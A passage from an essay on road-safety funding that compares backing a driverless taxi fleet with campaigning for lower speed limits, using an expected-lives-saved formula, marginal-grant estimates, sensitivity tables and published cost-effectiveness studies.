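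Their first rule is that the technology must itself do most of what is needed to solve the problem, so that little depends on how well people use it. A driverless car largely meets this rule because it drives the same way however tired its passenger is, though it still needs remote staff and has to recognise roadworks. An AI system that summarises long case files for tired staff in a benefits office does much worse, because the claimant gets the right decision only if the file is complete, the summary leaves out nothing important and the caseworker reads it properly.

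The second rule is that people must be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, even if researchers argue about which human drivers to compare with Waymo's cars. The benefits office could count how many cases it closes each day, but it might be closing them wrongly.

The third rule is that research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Scientists have been improving on the first vaccine, which came from trial and error, for more than two centuries. Driverless taxi services, which did not exist in 2008, can now be improved too, although each company has its own system. Language models are also a core that keeps getting better, but they are reliable only at producing text, and nobody has a comparable core for deciding a difficult claim.

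When a project doesn't meet these rules, Sarewitz and Nelson recommend that funders treat it as long-term research with a significant chance of failure. The benefits office could reasonably test AI summaries, but it shouldn't cut staff on the assumption that the summaries will work.

Some redesigns also meet all three rules, such as a cable barrier between opposing lanes. A lower speed limit fails the first because it depends on enforcement and drivers' cooperation, but it could still be the better choice if it saved enough lives. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz treat the rules as a screening step within a wider process of choosing technologies. That seems the right use for them, since they can't rank the candidates that remain.

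### Estimating the lives saved

A simple formula can rank them, at least roughly:

**expected benefit = harm × share addressed × effect × reach × years in force × chance of adoption, less side effects**

In a hypothetical region with 1,000 road deaths a year, a driverless fleet and a law to lower speeds are both possible over the next ten years. The numbers in this example are invented, except the effect of lower speeds, which comes from the power model. That model predicts about 34% fewer fatal crashes when traffic slows by 10%.

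| | Driverless fleet | Lower speeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm (deaths a year) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of deaths addressed | 100% | 40% |
| Effect where it applies | 80% fewer deaths | 34% fewer deaths |
| Average reach | 15% | 100% |
| Years in force | 10 | 8 |
| Chance of adoption | 60% | 40% |
| Expected lives saved | 720 | 435 |

The fleet's share of miles grows steadily from zero to 30%, so it averages 15%. The law takes two years to pass and applies only to roads where 40% of the deaths occur. The fleet would save 1,200 lives if it succeeded, and the law would save 1,088. These totals are not forecasts, because either option could fail and save no lives.

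The table leaves out side effects. If the fleet drove 1.85 miles for every mile it replaced, the extra travel would reduce its total from 720 to 567. Slower traffic takes more of people's time, which matters when deciding who should pay.

The fleet's lead depends heavily on how fast it grows. Waymo wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, up from 4,000 in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Streetsblog NYC's figures for New York imply about 147 miles per car per day, and at that rate 20,000 cars would do about 0.03% of American driving. If the fleet then doubled every year, it would reach about 30% in ten years, the same as in the table. But most of the growth would come at the end, so its average reach would be only about 4%, and it would save about 210 lives instead of 720, which would put the speed law well ahead.

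The law would also be the better option if the fleet grew evenly but reached only 18% of miles, or if the law had more than a 66% chance of passing.

### What one more grant would add

A funder rarely pays for the whole of either project. Suppose one grant could make the fleet available a month earlier, and another of the same size could raise the law's chance of passing from 40% to 50%.

Bringing the fleet forward by a month is equivalent to giving the region one extra month of the fleet at its final size. A twelfth of 1,000 deaths is about 83. Multiplying that by 30% of miles, an 80% effect and a 60% chance of success gives about 12 lives saved. The law would save 1,088 lives if it passed, so raising its chance of passing by ten percentage points would save about 109 lives on average.

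The law now ranks above the fleet. The fleet is the bigger project, but nearly all of its benefit would come without the grant, while the law will probably fail without help. Seidl and colleagues made the same kind of correction when they counted only the extra vehicles that a British law would reach.

The lead is about nine to one, so it would take a large change in any single assumption to reverse the ranking again:

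| Assumption | In the example | Where the two grants are equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time by which the grant brings the fleet forward | 1 month | About 9 months |
| Increase in the law's chance of passing | 10 points | About 1.1 points |
| Reduction in traffic speed | 10% | Just under 1% |
| Time the law stays in force | 8 years | About 11 months |

Smaller changes can together put the fleet grant ahead. If the fleet grant saved three months and the law grant raised the law's chance by only three percentage points, the fleet grant would add 36 lives and the law grant 33. A council that changes the signs but never enforces the new limit could easily produce the result in the third row by itself.

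The fleet grant would also be the better choice if it raised the fleet's chance of success by ten percentage points, because that would save an expected 120 more lives. A charity is unlikely to achieve this by giving money to a well-funded company. It might achieve it by solving a specific problem that holds back every company, such as a regulator's lack of a good test for whether a car recognises roadworks.

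### How much money each side already has

Private investors put $23.26 billion into autonomous vehicles worldwide between 1 January and 28 April 2026, compared with $10.18 billion in all of 2025 (S&P Global data, reported in Vidal and Gupta, 2026). Waymo raised $16 billion of that. The total also includes vehicles other than cars, and the next largest deal was $1.75 billion for a company that makes unmanned boats. In October, Waymo also borrowed $5 billion, its first loan (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*).

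The largest road-safety philanthropy is small compared with the losses of the Alphabet division that includes Waymo. In April 2026, Bloomberg Philanthropies (2026) committed $350 million over five years, or $70 million a year, to safer roads, vehicles and cycling in 13 countries, bringing its total since 2007 to $865 million. That Alphabet division lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). At about $22 million a day, it loses the equivalent of a year of Bloomberg's new grants in just over three days.

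The division's revenue and losses imply that it spends about $800 million a month. If a $10 million grant could speed up the fleet only by adding to that budget, it would cover about nine hours of spending. Waymo spends less than that, because the division includes other businesses, but it is still very generous to assume that a grant of that size would speed up the fleet by a month.

These figures show that driverless cars don't need charity, but the $70 million a year is only part of what is spent on safer roads. Governments pay for most road safety, and Los Angeles alone allocated $334 million to Vision Zero over nine years. Vital Strategies (2026), which helps to run Bloomberg's programme and so has an interest in its funding, says that global attention and investment have "too often fallen short". A funder can probably fill only part of that gap usefully, by paying for people to draft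 laws, train engineers and collect data in places where the government would act if it had help.

### What road-safety grants have bought

*Lives Saved in Low- and Middle-Income Countries by Road Safety Initiatives* (Hendrie, Lyle and Cameron, 2021) gives the best estimate of what Bloomberg's money has achieved. It estimates that $259 million of spending between 2007 and 2018 would save 311,758 lives by 2030, or one for every $831. New laws accounted for three quarters of the lives saved.

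Their method for laws resembles the formula above. They multiplied the deaths expected without the law by the change in the risky behaviour, such as riding without a helmet, and by how much the law reduces deaths, adjusted for how well police enforce it. Most of the lives counted are projected. Only 97,148 had been saved by 2018, and counting those alone raises the cost to about $2,700 per life.

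The projection is probably too optimistic, because Hendrie and colleagues assumed that national death tolls would keep rising as they had between 2010 and 2016. Road deaths worldwide fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, even though the number of vehicles grew by more than a billion, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). With fewer deaths overall, a law can prevent fewer, though laws like these may have caused some of the fall.

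A bigger problem is that their formula omits the chance that a country would have passed the law anyway. In the invented region, a grant raises the chance of a speed law from 40% to 50%. If the law then passes, the chance that the grant made the difference is only one in five (10 ÷ 50), so a funder who takes full credit overstates the grant's effect fivefold. Applying the same correction to Bloomberg's programme would raise the cost from $831 to about $4,200 per life, which would still be very cheap.

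Bloomberg Philanthropies says that policies it helped to pass have already saved nearly 900,000 lives, almost three times what Hendrie and colleagues projected for 2030. It doesn't explain in its announcement how the figure was calculated. A funder would do better to start from the published study and adjust its projection.

### Two older estimates for driverless cars

One well-known set of estimates dates from 2017, before driverless cars had much of a record. In *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across the 500 scenarios they modelled, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long run, and in some it led to hundreds of thousands more, largely because cars already on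 the road can improve sooner.

RAND's model was a good way to decide when to introduce automated cars, but that question is now partly settled. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, which would have met or come close to meeting the stricter of RAND's two policies on that measure. The question is still open for other companies and for roads unlike those Waymo has mostly used. Kalra and Groves compared only different dates for introducing automated cars, so their model can't show whether the same effort would save more lives if it went into slowing traffic.

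A year later, Freedman, Kim and Muennig estimated what the cars' safety would cost in *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. A privately bought driverless car would have cost $1,396,110 per QALY gained, about ten times the $140,000 they considered worth paying. They expected the cost per QALY to fall to $173,890 within five years, assuming equipment costs halved every two years.

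In the model, driverless taxis were cheaper overall than ordinary ones and potentially safer. Most of the saving seems to come from wages. A driverless taxi cost $150,000 more but saved a driver's salary of $27,760 a year, which would cover the difference in about five and a half years.

The safety data were limited. Waymo's cars had driven 2.1 million miles with an engineer aboard and been in 14 crashes, usually when another car rear-ended them. The Waymos' average speed at the time of the crash was 0.23 mph. Freedman and colleagues estimated the cars' risk of a crash at 1.3 times that of human drivers, and inferred from the low speeds that their risk of a fatal crash was only 2%.

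Waymo has now driven more than a hundred times as many miles, with nobody at the wheel, and IIHS found 68% fewer crashes instead of 30% more. The economic forecast has been less accurate. Its five years ended in 2023, and families still can't buy a driverless car. Freedman and colleagues were right that taxis would come first, but losses at Waymo's parent division suggest the taxis aren't yet cheap to run.

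### What a developer has to consider

A developer and a funder could agree on every number in the formula and still have good reasons to choose differently, because a developer is limited by what its staff can do. Engineers who train driving software could do little to help a campaign for a speed law, but they could build better emergency braking or speed assistance, which would reach many more cars in the next few years.

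A company that depends on private equity investors also needs something to sell. Elizabeth Todd, a lawyer who works on private equity deals, told Vidal and Gupta that investors want "concrete growth and an exit route within the next five to 10 years". A driverless taxi service might offer that, but a safer junction can't because it has no customers. The company may therefore have to leave the more valuable project to somebody else.

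Liability can push a developer towards a worse product. A company that runs driverless cars is responsible for how they drive, but a carmaker that sells partial automation can leave much of the responsibility with the driver. If courts and regulators allow this, partial automation will look cheaper to sell even where it prevents fewer crashes.

A developer that runs its own fleet has unusual control over deployment. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction area on US Route 101, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city. A supplier of emergency brakes could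 not withdraw its product that quickly from cars people already own.

The same episode shows how easily a regulator can interrupt the benefits. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, yet it lost its freeway service for the second time that year. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. If he is right about public expectations, a developer should estimate fewer years in force and a lower chance of adoption than the robotaxis' crash rate alone would justify.

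### What a funder has to consider

A funder doesn't need revenue, so it can pay for things that no company would. Its main difficulty is that many of these depend on politicians. In the invented region, the law has a 50% chance of failing even after the grant, in which case the money would have achieved nothing.

Funding several campaigns reduces this risk. With ten similar regions, a funder could expect five laws instead of four, and the chance that all ten campaigns fail would be about one in a thousand. That probability assumes that the campaigns succeed or fail independently. Ontario banned speed cameras in every city at once, so ten grants in one province are much riskier than ten in different countries.

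The law's effect is easier to measure than the fleet's. The law would prevent 136 of 1,000 deaths a year, while chance alone typically moves the annual total by about 32. Researchers should be able to detect the effect within a year or two by comparing the region with a similar one. Speeding up the fleet would save 12 lives over ten years, which is too few to detect, so a funder who chooses it has to rely on the reasoning behind the estimate.

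It is much harder to measure whether the grant caused the law to pass. Before making each grant, a funder can write down how likely it thinks the law is to pass without the money. Over many grants, it can then check whether the laws pass more often than it estimated. It could also choose some recipients by lottery. Bloomberg Philanthropies plans a competition to pick 25 cities for training and technical help with cycle routes. If it drew the last places at random from the cities that barely qualified, it could later compare the cities that won those places with the ones that didn't, at almost no extra cost.

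### Reversibility

Being able to stop a project makes it safer to try. Suppose a new measure has a 70% chance of saving 100 lives a year and a 30% chance of causing 150 extra deaths a year. On average it saves 25 lives a year, or 250 over ten years if nobody can undo it. If officials can tell after one year whether it is causing deaths, and stop it if so, the expected total rises to 655 (25 in the first year, then an average of 70 a year for nine years).

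A company can take driverless software off the road in a day, but the changes that follow its adoption are harder to reverse. A city that closes bus routes because people have switched to robotaxis can't quickly bring them back, and taxi drivers who have left for other jobs may not return.

A city can test a narrower street with paint and plastic posts before it pours any concrete. But opponents can also get such a measure reversed more easily, as Los Angeles found when it put the traffic lanes back in Playa del Rey. If the hypothetical speed law lasted four years instead of eight, the grant would save an additional 54 lives instead of 109. A sensible compromise is to make a measure easy to reverse during a trial, with agreed criteria for keeping it, and harder to reverse afterwards.

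### Who bears the cost

Investors currently cover most of the driverless fleet's losses. Taxi drivers would lose income if the fleet succeeded, because the main saving in the 2018 model comes from not paying their wages. Cyclists and pedestrians did not agree to share the road with the cars, although they stand to gain a lot if the cars are as safe as Waymo's record suggests.

The speed law costs the funder little, but it lengthens drivers' trips. Suppose the affected roads carry 20 billion miles of driving a year at an average of 40 mph. Slowing the traffic to 36 mph would add about 56 million hours a year, or roughly 410,000 hours for each death prevented. At $20 an hour, the delay would cost about $8 million per death prevented. The US transport department values preventing a death at more than $13 million, so the law would still be worthwhile, especially as it would prevent injuries too.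 But the margin isn't huge, and counting passengers' time would narrow it. On a fast road with few crashes, the value of the time lost to the same cut in speed could easily exceed the benefit.

This is a reason to slow traffic first where deaths are concentrated, and to prefer changes such as roundabouts and cable barriers where they protect people without much delay. It also helps explain why the law has only a 40% chance of passing.

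### When to fund both

In the invented region, a government that could afford both projects should do both, because they overlap very little. During the eight years when the law could be in force, a successful fleet would drive an average of 18% of miles and prevent about 14% of deaths, leaving the law slightly fewer to prevent. There is a 24% chance that both projects succeed, so the expected overlap is about 38 lives, and together they would save an expected total of roughly 1,120.

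A small funder, though, should give each grant to the project where it would save more lives, not split its money for balance, because private investors are already backing the fleet. Later grants to the same campaign usually achieve less. If four successive grants raise the law's chance of passing by ten, five, two and one percentage points, they save about 109, 54, 22 and 11 lives in expectation. A grant to the fleet saves 12, so it is the better choice only after the law has received three grants.

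Some projects improve an institution and also help AI systems work better. The US transport department supports the Work Zone Data Exchange, a common format for road agencies to publish live information about roadworks and lane closures. Driverless cars could use it to avoid closed roads, and navigation apps could use it to warn human drivers that traffic ahead has slowed. A grant that helped a state publish accurate data would be useful even if the number of driverless cars there never grew.
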